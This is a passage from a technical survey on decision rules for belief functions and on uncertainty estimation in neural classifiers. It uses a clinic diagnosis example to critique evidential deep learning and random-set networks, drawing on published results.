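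Pignistic probabilities depend on the list of possibilities, as the power-plant guard's did, so splitting an entry can also reverse a decision. If the developers replace "cold" with four separate cold viruses, {flu, cold} becomes a set of five and the frame a set of six. Flu's pignistic probability falls to 0.5 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/6, or 0.593, and the clinic abstains, although its evidence hasn't changed. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) describes an investor who averages over economic scenarios and chooses different shares after splitting one scenario into a version with life on Mars and a version without.

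Smets's rule for choosing the betting frame is to combine two answers into one entry if the stakes on them must always be equal. A clinic that treats all four viruses alike should therefore keep "cold" as a single entry. The rule works when the treatments are known in advance. Denœux calls the betting frame a critical design issue that people often overlook. He also reports Wilson's proof that, across all finer frames, the pignistic expected value ranges between the worst-case and best-case values, which are 0.5 and 1 for naming flu.

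### Assuming the worst

A more cautious clinic gives each focal set the value of its worst member. Naming flu is worth 1 on {flu}. It is worth 0 on {flu, cold}, because the patient might have a cold, and 0 on the frame. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the clinic abstains.

This average is the lower expected utility. It equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the credal set, and choosing the option with the highest such value is called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). Taking the best member of each focal set instead gives the upper expected utility, which is 1 for flu. When a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the lower and upper expected utilities are the answer's belief and plausibility.

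The worst-case rule can lead the two clinics to different decisions. If abstaining is worth 0.3, the clinic that measured an even split answers, because naming flu has a worst-case expected utility of 1/3 there. The clinic with no records abstains, because its worst-case value for naming flu is 0.

People often choose as this rule predicts. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse. Denœux shows that lower expected utility fits both, since the guaranteed chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, but 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3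 for "red or yellow". Bayesians can accept that this describes how people choose and still think the choices are mistaken.

The rule can also lead to abstaining when no probability would justify it. Suppose a clinic has narrowed the illness down to flu or a cold, knows nothing more, and values abstention at 0.45. Each diagnosis is worth 0 in the worst case, so the clinic abstains. But one of the two diagnoses has an expected value of at least 0.5, whatever the probability of flu. The clinic could guarantee an expected value of 0.5 by tossing a fair coin to choose between them.

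### Choosing how pessimistic to be

Hurwicz's rule mixes the two extremes:

value = α × lower expected utility + (1 − α) × upper expected utility

The pessimism index α is a number between 0 and 1. Naming flu is worth 1 − 0.5α, so the clinic answers if α is below 0.8.

Denœux sets out an argument for rules of this kind by the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray. Jaffray held that when we know only that the result lies in some set, the set's value should depend only on its best and worst members. Suppose the best and worst results in one set are at least as good as those in another. We can then imagine two options whose possible results are exactly those two sets, with the first option at least as good as the second whatever happens. If we know nothing about what will happen, we have no reason to prefer the second. Anyone who accepts this argument must reject pignistic averaging, which gave {flu,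 cold} a lower value once the developers had split "cold" into four.

The difficulty is choosing α. Strat interpreted it as the decision-maker's probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. A Bayesian could fairly ask why someone who is willing to state that probability would object to stating one for flu. Ma and colleagues proposed calculating α from how much mass lies on large sets, so that more ambiguous evidence makes the decision-maker more cautious. Denœux considers their proposal weakly justified.

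### Leaving several options open

Other rules only eliminate options, and more than one may survive:

- Interval dominance eliminates an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.
- Maximality eliminates an option if one particular alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is the best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution in the set.

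For the nurse's note, naming a cold is worth at most 0.5 and naming pneumonia at most 0.2. Since abstaining is worth 0.6, all of these rules eliminate both diagnoses. They keep flu and abstention because the probability of flu could be above or below 0.6.

| Rule | Value of naming flu | Decision, if abstaining is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pignistic probability | 0.717 | name flu |
| Lower expected utility | 0.5 | abstain |
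| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | name flu |
| Interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility | 0.5 to 1 | either |

The elimination rules can reject different options. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value | Rules that keep it |
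|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | all three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | all three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | all three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

Interval dominance keeps bet 6 because its range of expected values overlaps those of the other bets, even though bet 1 has a higher expected value at every allowed chance of heads. Bet 5 resembles abstaining, since it pays the same whatever happens. The worst-case rule selects it because no other bet guarantees an expected value of at least 2.35. E-admissibility eliminates it because either bet 2 or bet 3 is better at every chance of heads. Two people with the same evidence and payoffs can therefore disagree about whether abstaining is a reasonable option if they use different rules.

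Troffaes notes that the elimination rules never keep more options when the credal set shrinks. Γ-maximin usually picks one option even under complete ignorance. Troffaes also cites Seidenfeld's argument against using Γ-maximin for a sequence of decisions, where dilation can give someone a reason to avoid free evidence. Interval dominance seems the hardest elimination rule to defend, because it can keep an option that is worse than a rival under every distribution.

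*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) also leaves some options unranked, because it makes the utilities themselves intervals. But the clinic must still choose what to do with its patient. If it abstains whenever neither flu nor abstention is ruled out, it will name flu only when flu's lowest value is above 0.6, as under the worst-case rule.

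### Answering with a set

A system that can't settle on one disease can report several instead of declining to answer. Machine learning researchers call this set-valued classification. After Dempster's rule combined the nurse's note with the pharmacist's call, the probability of flu was between 0.375 and 0.75, of a cold between 0.25 and 0.625, and of pneumonia between 0 and 0.15. If the clinic compares only these three diagnoses, interval dominance eliminates pneumonia and the system can report "flu or a cold". That answer is useful if a doctor can treat both diseases or order a test that distinguishes them.

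Such answers are harder to score than single ones. A simple method gives a set of k answers a score of 1/k if it contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't. A correct pair then scores 0.5, the same as the average score from picking one of its members at random.

Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá argued in 2012 that a user may still prefer the pair to a guess, because the pair reliably contains the truth while a guess is only sometimes right. Their score, utility-discounted accuracy, adds a bonus to reflect some users' dislike of that variability. Two common versions score a correct set of k answers as 1.6x − 0.6x² and 2.2x − 1.2x², where x = 1/k, so a correct pair scores 0.65 or 0.80.

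The pignistic probabilities for the combined evidence are 0.54 for flu, 0.41 for a cold and 0.05 for pneumonia. With those probabilities, the expected scores are:

| Answer | No bonus | Correct pair scores 0.65 | Correct pair scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Flu or a cold | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Any of the three | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

With either bonus, the pair is the best answer. Under the 0.65 version, a pair beats a single answer whenever the second disease is more than 54% as probable as the first. This calculation doesn't need a belief function, since an ordinary classifier can apply it to its own probabilities.

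### Credal classifiers and thresholds

A credal classifier uses a set of probability distributions and returns several classes when the set doesn't favour one. To test whether this helps, researchers need to compare it with an ordinary classifier that declines the same share of cases. Otherwise the credal classifier may look more accurate only because it skipped the hard cases.

In 2008, Corani and Zaffalon tested a credal version of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats symptoms as independent once the disease is known. Ordinary naive Bayes was considerably less accurate on the cases where the credal version returned several classes. On the other cases, the two performed about equally well. The credal version therefore identified cases that were hard for naive Bayes, but this doesn't establish that it beats a threshold, which might have identified many of the same cases.

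A small calculation shows where the two methods should differ. Suppose a clinic looks up earlier patients with the same symptoms, all of whom had flu or a cold. One system declines to answer unless more than 60% of these patients had the same disease. Another applies interval dominance to the intervals from Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, with s = 2.

| Earlier patients | Share with flu | Threshold of 0.6 | Interval dominance |
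|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flu, no colds | 1.00 | flu | flu or cold |
| 2 flu, 1 cold | 0.67 | flu | flu or cold |
| 7 flu, 3 colds | 0.70 | flu | flu |
| 550 flu, 450 colds | 0.55 | declines | flu |

The credal system withholds a single diagnosis when it has few records, and the threshold system does so when the diseases are almost equally common. In the last row, the credal system names flu and will be wrong for 45% of such patients. Its intervals are narrow, but its decision rule doesn't check whether a 55% chance of being right is good enough. Adding abstention as an option with a value of 0.6 would correct this.

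The threshold system looks worst in the top row, where it relies on one patient. A Bayesian with a flat prior would give flu a probability of 0.67 there instead of 1, so an ordinary prior already reduces some of the overconfidence. An experiment in which the ordinary classifier uses raw frequencies would therefore exaggerate the advantage of credal sets. Credal classifiers seem most likely to help when data are scarce and least likely when the classes overlap.

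### When caution costs too much

A system can avoid every error by declining every case, and wide intervals can make it decline nearly every one. If a designer discounts a clinic's only source by 45%, no disease can have a belief above 0.55. If abstention is worth 0.6, a system using the worst-case rule will then decline to diagnose any patient, however clear the source's report is.

Intervals also widen when a system combines many uncertain estimates. Suppose 10 of 100 earlier flu patients had a certain symptom. With s = 2, Walley's model puts the chance of that symptom between 10/102 and 12/102, so the upper limit is 1.2 times the lower. If a classifier multiplies 20 such estimates that can vary separately, the upper limit becomes 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times the lower. If the estimates for a cold are just as uncertain and the symptoms appear to favour flu by 30 to 1, the true ratio could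 be as low as 30/38, or about 0.8, so the classifier can't rule out a cold.

The choice of rule can add to the problem. Denœux compares four investments under a mass function over three economic scenarios:

| Investment | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 49.3 |

Interval dominance eliminates none of the investments, because all the ranges overlap. But investment 2 has both the highest lower value and the highest upper value, so Hurwicz's rule selects it at every level of pessimism. An investor who refused to choose would give up a good option for no clear benefit. Denœux describes a weaker test, interval bound dominance, under which one option is preferred to another when its lower and upper values are both at least as high, and this leaves only investment 2.

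Developers can discourage excessive caution by penalizing imprecision when they evaluate models. *Epistemic Deep Learning* proposes a metric that combines the distance between a model's credal set and the correct answer with the set's non-specificity, or imprecision. Without a penalty for imprecision, a model could score well by always returning the set of all distributions, which is certain to contain the right one. A parameter, λ, controls how heavily imprecision counts. The ranking of two models can change with λ, so developers should set it before comparing them, based on how much an unanswered case harms users.

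## Does evidential deep learning measure what a network does not know?

The masses in the clinic examples came from a doctor's judgement or from counted records. A neural network that classifies chest X-rays has neither, so its developers need another way to get a mass function. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) proposed training a network to output one directly. Their method brought the vocabulary of belief functions into deep learning.

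### Turning evidence into belief

An evidential network replaces softmax with a function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU, which changes every negative score to 0. The output for class k is its evidence, eₖ. Sensoy and colleagues convert the evidence into masses with subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's formalism linking belief functions to Dirichlet distributions. For K classes:

S = K + the total evidence

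bₖ, the belief in class k = eₖ/S

u, the uncertainty = K/S

Suppose the network outputs evidence of 4 for flu, 1 for a cold and 0 for pneumonia. Then S is 8 and u is 3/8, or 0.375.

| | Evidence | Belief | Dirichlet parameter | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5/8 |
| Cold | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 2/8 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |

In belief-function terms, u is the mass on the whole frame. The Dirichlet parameters are the evidence plus 1, the same as those of a flat prior updated on five patients, four with flu and one with a cold. The Dirichlet's mean probabilities equal the pignistic probabilities. For flu, both are 5/8, which is its mass of 0.5 plus a third of the 0.375 on the whole frame. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same masses for those five patients if s is 3.

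Zero evidence gives u = 1, the vacuous mass function. Evidence of 10,000 for each disease gives u = 0.0001. The format can therefore distinguish the clinic with no records from the clinic with 30,000.

An evidential network can express only a small part of what belief functions can, because it assigns mass only to single classes and the whole frame. With ten classes, those are 11 of the 1,023 non-empty sets. The network could not output the nurse's note, which has a mass of 0.3 on {flu, cold}. Moving that 0.3 to the whole frame would raise the plausibility of pneumonia from 0.2 to 0.5. The network also cannot assign mass to an unlisted disease, so for the whooping-cough patient we can at best hope for a high u.

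The value of u also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, five units of evidence would leave u at 0.995. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite a suggestion by Jøsang and colleagues to replace K in these formulas with a small constant such as 2.

### The loss function

In Walley's model, somebody counted the patients. The evidence from a network is only an output, and its size depends on the loss that the developers minimise during training. Let pⱼ be the mean probability of disease j, and let yⱼ be 1 for the patient's actual disease and 0 for the others. Sensoy and colleagues' loss for one patient is

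the sum over j of (yⱼ − pⱼ)² + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/(S + 1)

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the mean probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses, but these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

If the patient in the example has flu, the error is 0.219 and the variance 0.059, for a total of 0.278. If the network had instead output evidence of (49, 19, 9), the mean probabilities would still be 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, but S would be 80 and u only 0.0375. The error would be unchanged and the variance would drop to 0.007, so the loss would be lower, whichever disease the patient had. This part of the loss therefore favours more evidence even when the predictions are no better.

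Sensoy and colleagues counter this with a regulariser, an extra term that penalises evidence for the wrong diseases. They remove the correct disease's evidence from the Dirichlet distribution and use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the result is from a flat distribution. They multiply this divergence by a weight λ, which rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. With λ at 1, the penalty for evidence of (4, 1, 0) is 0.27 if the patient has flu and 1.24 if she has a cold.

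The aim is to make the total evidence shrink to zero for patients the network can't classify correctly. But a network can fail to classify patients because the diseases look alike, however many records it has. We can check what the full loss favours for groups of patients with identical X-rays, assuming λ is 1 and the network can fit each group separately:

| Training records in the group | Evidence that minimises the loss | u |
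|---|---|---|
| one patient, with flu | unlimited for flu, 0 for the others | approaches 0 |
| 10,000 with flu, 10,000 with colds | about 0.25 each for flu and a cold | 0.86 |
| 10,000 with each of the three diseases | about 0.08 for each | 0.93 |
| none | the loss doesn't determine it | anything |

If a clinic has 30,000 records split evenly between diagnoses, u should be near 0, but minimising the loss pushes it towards 0.93. If there is only one flu patient, u should stay high, but minimising the loss pushes it towards 0. In practice, real values will be less extreme because a network's outputs for different patients affect each other and training stops early. But for patients like those in the training data, u still depends on how mixed the diagnoses are, not on how many records there are.

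### What could teach a network its own ignorance?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, explain why a different loss may not solve this. A network can learn the probability of flu because the training data contain many patients with and without it. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, it would need a sample of probabilities, which can't exist because patients with a given description have only one true probability of flu. The training labels therefore can't show how uncertain the network should be, so that information has to come from a prior.

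Bengs and colleagues then consider losses that, like Sensoy and colleagues', average an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution. Without a regulariser, the average is lowest when all the weight is on a single probability, whatever the sample size. After seven heads in ten tosses, a learner that minimised such a loss would put all the weight on 0.7 as the chance of heads, leaving no uncertainty about that value.

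With a regulariser, the result depends on λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and found the second-order distribution with the lowest regularised loss, repeating this ten times for each setting. They measured its uncertainty by its entropy, from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for a flat distribution:

| Tosses | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.38 | 9.62 | 9.96 |
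| 1,000 | 0 | 4.87 | 6.43 | 8.19 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1.58 | 3.22 | 4.87 |

Bengs and colleagues emphasise that λ determines the uncertainty almost arbitrarily. The table also shows, more favourably for the method, that uncertainty falls as tosses accumulate once λ is at least 0.1. However, this may be because of how the simulation applied the penalty. The entropy was nearly the same for 100 tosses with λ = 1 (8.189) and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 (8.190), as we would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset. With a logarithmic loss and λ = 1, a single penalty of this kind gives ordinary Bayesian updating, so λ is no longer arbitrary.

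Evidential networks instead apply the penalty to every training example. With ten times as many patients, the total penalty is ten times as large, so the data never outweigh the prior.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues object in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that the proofs by Bengs and colleagues wrongly assign an entropy of 0 to a distribution concentrated on one point. The correct value is minus infinity, so any positive λ prevents complete certainty. The correction doesn't help the unregularised loss, because the argument that more evidence always lowers that loss doesn't use entropy.

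In a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs and colleagues asked whether any score could make honest second-order forecasts optimal, as the Brier score does for ordinary forecasts. They showed that existing losses don't. Seidenfeld and colleagues found a similar difficulty in scoring intervals.

### More data, same uncertainty

Shen and colleagues work out what a large family of evidential methods would learn from unlimited data. For the versions based on a logarithmic loss, the ideal Dirichlet parameter for each disease is

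1 + (the true probability of the disease)/λ

Suppose patients with a certain X-ray have a 0.7 chance of flu, 0.2 of a cold and 0.1 of pneumonia. With λ = 0.1, the ideal parameters are 8, 3 and 2, so u is 3/13, or 0.23. The formula doesn't include the number of patients, so the target is the same for a thousand records as for a million. It also gives the same u for every kind of patient in the training data. The target for Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss has no such simple formula, but Shen and colleagues show that the target for a version with a simpler regulariser doesn't depend on sample size either.

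They tested the prediction by training four related methods on image datasets of increasing size. Accuracy on new images rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

The choice of λ can change a decision. In the example, the belief in flu is 7/13, or 0.54, with λ = 0.1 and 70/103, or 0.68, with λ = 0.01. If abstaining is worth 0.6, a clinic that assumes the worst will abstain with the first setting and name flu with the second. Because the size of these masses reflects a training setting and not the strength of the evidence, it would be unwise to combine them with a nurse's note using Dempster's rule.

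### Comparing uncertainty with retraining

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a way to check an evidential network's uncertainty directly. If we collected many new training sets of the same size and trained an ordinary network on each, the predictions for one patient would vary. Jürgens and colleagues call the distribution of these predictions the reference distribution, and they argue that an evidential network's second-order distribution should be close to it.

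They ran this check on artificial data with one input, x, and two classes. The probability of the positive class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back as x went from 0 to 0.5. The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 points, all with x below 0.5, and the researchers examined predictions for x up to 1. They resampled each training set 100 times to estimate the reference distribution.

An evidential network with an averaged loss and no regulariser showed almost no uncertainty anywhere, even where it had no data. Adding a regulariser with λ = 0.01 widened its 95% bands, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. The gap remained large for settings of λ from 0 to 0.5.

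Jürgens and colleagues also studied losses that use only the mean probabilities, including one of the logarithmic losses that Sensoy and colleagues rejected. Such a loss gives evidence of (4, 1, 0) and evidence of (49, 19, 9) the same score, although u is ten times higher for the first. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of data could determine which is right. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points with different random starting weights, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely between networks.

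A regulariser makes the results more stable, but Jürgens and colleagues show that it fixes the total uncertainty across the training points at a level that depends on the regularisation weight λ. They prove only that some values of λ give the wrong distribution, which leaves open whether a developer could find a good one. Finding it would require the reference distribution, which the method was meant to avoid computing.

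Someone could also object to the standard used to judge the network. Jürgens and colleagues concede that this standard depends on the network's design and training, and that it isn't the only correct measure of epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian would compare the network with a posterior distribution instead. But the unregularised network's almost complete certainty in regions without data would be wrong by either standard.

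### When zero evidence stops learning

Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found a more practical problem. A network learns by adjusting its weights according to the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If ReLU has turned every score for a patient into 0, a small change in the weights leaves the scores at 0, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that patient's diagnosis. Total ignorance is the right output for an unfamiliar patient, but the network can get stuck giving it for patients in its training data.

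Pandey and Yu showed this with four images of handwritten digits. An ordinary softmax network soon classified all four correctly, whereas an evidential network got stuck at two. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the results for one logarithmic loss were:

| Function that produces the evidence | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 61.3% |
| Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU | 74.5% |
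| Exponential | 76.1% |
| Exponential, with Pandey and Yu's correction | 76.4% |

With the squared-error loss and ReLU, accuracy was only 31.5%. The exponential function never gives exactly zero evidence, but its gradient is very small when the evidence is very small.

The RED correction adds a training term that increases the evidence for the correct class, most strongly when u is high. In one test with a strong regulariser, 48,318 of the 50,000 training images had an average evidence of at most 0.01 per class under the exponential version. RED reduced that number to 30. RED solves the learning problem but makes the evidence depend on another training term, so it doesn't make u a better measure of how much data the network has seen.

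### Can the numbers still rank unfamiliar inputs?

If unfamiliar patients tend to get higher values of u than familiar ones, a clinic can send the patients with the highest values to a doctor, so it may not need u to be correct in absolute terms. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting out-of-distribution inputs needs only this kind of ranking, which they think probably explains why evidential methods do well at it.

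Recent users defend the method in similar terms. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates relevance from users' clicks, accepts the theoretical criticism but treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic. It relies on an entropy regulariser and early stopping to prevent false certainty. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, also allows that its evidential outputs may be heuristics rather than exact Bayesian uncertainties. But it sets the strength of a prior from the size of these outputs, which a good ranking alone would not justify.

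Sensoy and colleagues' experiments gave early support for the ranking defence. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. Its predictions for the letters were closer to an even split than those of the other methods they compared. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, against 99.4% for softmax. But to treat all the methods alike, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean probabilities, which ignores the amount of evidence, so the comparison is a poor test of u.

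Other tests compare u directly with simpler scores. Pandey and Yu tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-100 recognised photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. RED's u scored 0.883, and an ordinary network's highest softmax probability scored 0.867. The ReLU version scored 0.743.

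Liu and colleagues report results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. They scored each network twice, once using its highest mean probability and once using u. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100 is perfect:

| Method | House numbers, highest probability | House numbers, u | CIFAR-100, highest probability | CIFAR-100, u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
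| Original evidential learning | 78.9 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| R-EDL, which tunes the K in u = K/S | 85.0 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, GEDL | 89.3 | 92.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 |

For the first two methods, u did no better than the highest probability. This is unsurprising, because if nearly all the evidence is for one class, the highest probability is about 1 − u(K − 1)/K, so u and the highest probability rank the images in the same order. With GEDL, u did better on house numbers and worse on CIFAR-100. The GEDL results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6.0 and 5.1 points.

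Shen and colleagues attribute the rankings to how the methods are trained. The target for familiar inputs has a large total, S, and some methods also train the network to give a small total for unfamiliar ones. An existing type of detector does almost the same with the overall level of an ordinary network's raw scores. When Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, smaller values always gave better detection. The best settings for detection were therefore those that pushed the evidence for familiar images highest. This helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but it makes the evidence a poor measure of how much the network knows.

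### Attempts at repair

Work on improved versions has continued, including *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025). Liu and colleagues' GEDL keeps the Dirichlet output but changes how training controls the evidence. It replaces the K in the numerator of u with a weight that shrinks towards a constant as evidence grows, and it regularises all the evidence, including that for the correct class.

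They also reinterpret u as a measure of distributional uncertainty, the spread of the class probabilities given the network's weights. In their account, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the weights themselves, and an evidential network has none because training produces a single set. They accept that u need not vanish with unlimited data.

As support, they show that u closely follows two standard measures of distributional uncertainty. But all three come from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S, so they would move together even if the network's evidence were badly wrong. In a more informative test on increasingly corrupted images, the three measures rose together, while disagreement among several separately trained networks followed a different pattern. This supports the view that u doesn't measure uncertainty about the weights, but the clinic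 still has no measure of how much it would learn from more records.

Shen and colleagues' fix gives an evidential network examples of uncertainty to learn from, which the labels don't provide. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The networks trained on subsets should agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. Shen and colleagues found that the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty changed as it should with the amount of data.

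This method, bootstrap distillation, was the best or nearly the best in their tests at detecting unfamiliar images and predicting which classifications were wrong. Its advantage over the original evidential methods was clearest on CIFAR-100. Developers have to train all the other networks first, but they need to run only one when a patient arrives.

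## Do networks that predict belief or possibility functions do better?

An evidential network can't put mass on a pair of diseases such as {flu, cold}. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues removed this limit in *Random-Set Neural Networks* (2023, presented at ICLR 2025) by training a network to predict beliefs for sets of classes. The method is called a random-set neural network (RS-NN) because a mass function can be read as the probabilities of drawing each set at random.

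### Choosing which sets to predict

A network with one output per subset would need 1,024 outputs for ten classes and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. RS-NN therefore has a budget of K sets with more than one class, which the developers choose before training:

1. Run the training images through an ordinary trained classifier and record its features, the numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each image.
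2. Compress each image's features to three numbers with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each class and draw an ellipsoid that covers 95% of it.
4. For each set of classes, divide the volume that all its ellipsoids share by the total volume they cover, and keep the K sets with the highest ratios.

The search starts with pairs of classes and stops when larger sets no longer change the list. Manchingal and colleagues used 20 sets for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for ImageNet, which makes 30 and 4,000 outputs once the single classes are added. Choosing the sets took two minutes for CIFAR-10 and an hour for ImageNet.

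### From labels to beliefs and back

A patient with flu gets a training label of 1 for flu and for every set in the budget that contains flu, and 0 for everything else. The network scores each set separately, and the loss sums their cross-entropies. Two small penalties discourage negative masses and masses that sum to more than 1.

Suppose the budget contains flu, cold, pneumonia and {flu, cold}, and the network gives them beliefs of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Möbius inversion gives the pair {flu, cold} a mass of 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2. The four masses sum to 0.9, so the remaining 0.1 goes to the whole frame. If the pair's belief were 0.55, its mass would be −0.05, and the method would reset it to 0.

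The network predicts the disease with the highest pignistic probability. For flu, this is 0.5 + 0.2/2 + 0.1/3, or about 0.63. Flu's probability within the credal set runs from 0.5 to 0.8, and Manchingal and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the width of this interval, 0.3. Their network has no output for "none of these" because, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* explains, closed-world training data contain no examples of it.

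However, training on these labels never rewards a wide interval. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain X-ray have flu, 20% have a cold and 10% have pneumonia. The cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each set its true share, which is 0.9 for {flu, cold}. The pair's mass is then 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 0, and both penalties and the interval's width are also zero. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would output an ordinary probability distribution, whether it had seen ten such patients or 10,000. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same loss to classify the nodes of a graph, and that loss has the same minimum.

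This is better than evidential learning in one respect, since mixed diagnoses don't raise the epistemic uncertainty. But intervals have width only where the network's separate outputs don't add up. That may well happen more often for unfamiliar images, which would make the width a useful warning. The width would still be a by-product of imperfect training, and it wouldn't reliably distinguish the clinic with no records from the clinic with 30,000.

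### Results from the method's authors

Manchingal and colleagues compared RS-NN with an ordinary network, an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and two Bayesian methods, the Laplace Bridge and function-space variational inference (FSVI). Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The detection columns give AUROC scores for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

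| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Calibration error | Detecting house numbers | ImageNet accuracy | Calibration error | Detecting ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-NN | 93.5% | 0.048 | 0.949 | 79.9% | 0.142 | 0.604 |
| Ensemble of five | 92.7% | 0.048 | 0.938 | 78.8% | 0.194 | 0.554 |
| Ordinary network | 92.1% | 0.067 | 0.931 | 78.6% | 0.400 | 0.543 |
| Laplace Bridge | 90.0% | 0.059 | 0.881 | 72.5% | 0.581 | 0.411 |
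| FSVI | 80.3% | 0.052 | 0.806 | 62.6% | 0.389 | 0.506 |

RS-NN has the best accuracy and detection in every column, and ties with the ensemble on calibration for CIFAR-10. Its lead in detection is larger on photographs of scenery, where it scores 0.974, against 0.943 for the ensemble and 0.878 for the ordinary network. ImageNet-O is a deliberately hard test, made of images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that a trained classifier confidently assigned to one of them. A score of 0.604 on this test is only slightly better than chance.

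Training on CIFAR-10 took 113 minutes for RS-NN, 85 for the ordinary network, 108 for the Laplace Bridge, 427 for the ensemble and 1,518 for FSVI. A developer who also had to train the ordinary classifier that supplies RS-NN's features would need about 200 minutes, still less than half the ensemble's time. At test time, RS-NN is as fast as an ordinary network, at 1.9 milliseconds per image. The paper lists over 13,000 milliseconds for the ensemble but doesn't explain why, when five such networks should need about 10.

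Some of the baselines look weak. Manchingal and colleagues trained every method with a common recipe instead of tuning each one, and they acknowledge that FSVI does better with the smaller network it was designed for. For their own method, they used the penalty weights and the K that had given the highest test accuracy in their trials. The ordinary network was also easy to beat on calibration on ImageNet because it was too uncertain for its accuracy. It was right 79% of the time, but its average entropy was at least that of an even split among 80 classes.

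Their results on deliberate attacks are also weaker evidence of robustness than they look. They altered CIFAR-10 images to mislead each network, using an attack that follows the gradient. At the attack's strongest setting, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%, while RS-NN's fell only to 60%. They explain that RS-NN's gradient is often zero, in which case the attack leaves the image unchanged. An attack that doesn't use gradients might still succeed.

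### A possibility function over predictions

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, start from uncertainty about the network's weights. Their method, DAPPr, gives each setting of the weights a possibility equal to its relative likelihood on the training data. A prediction then gets the possibility of the best setting that produces it:

g(p) = the largest possibility of any weights that predict p for this patient

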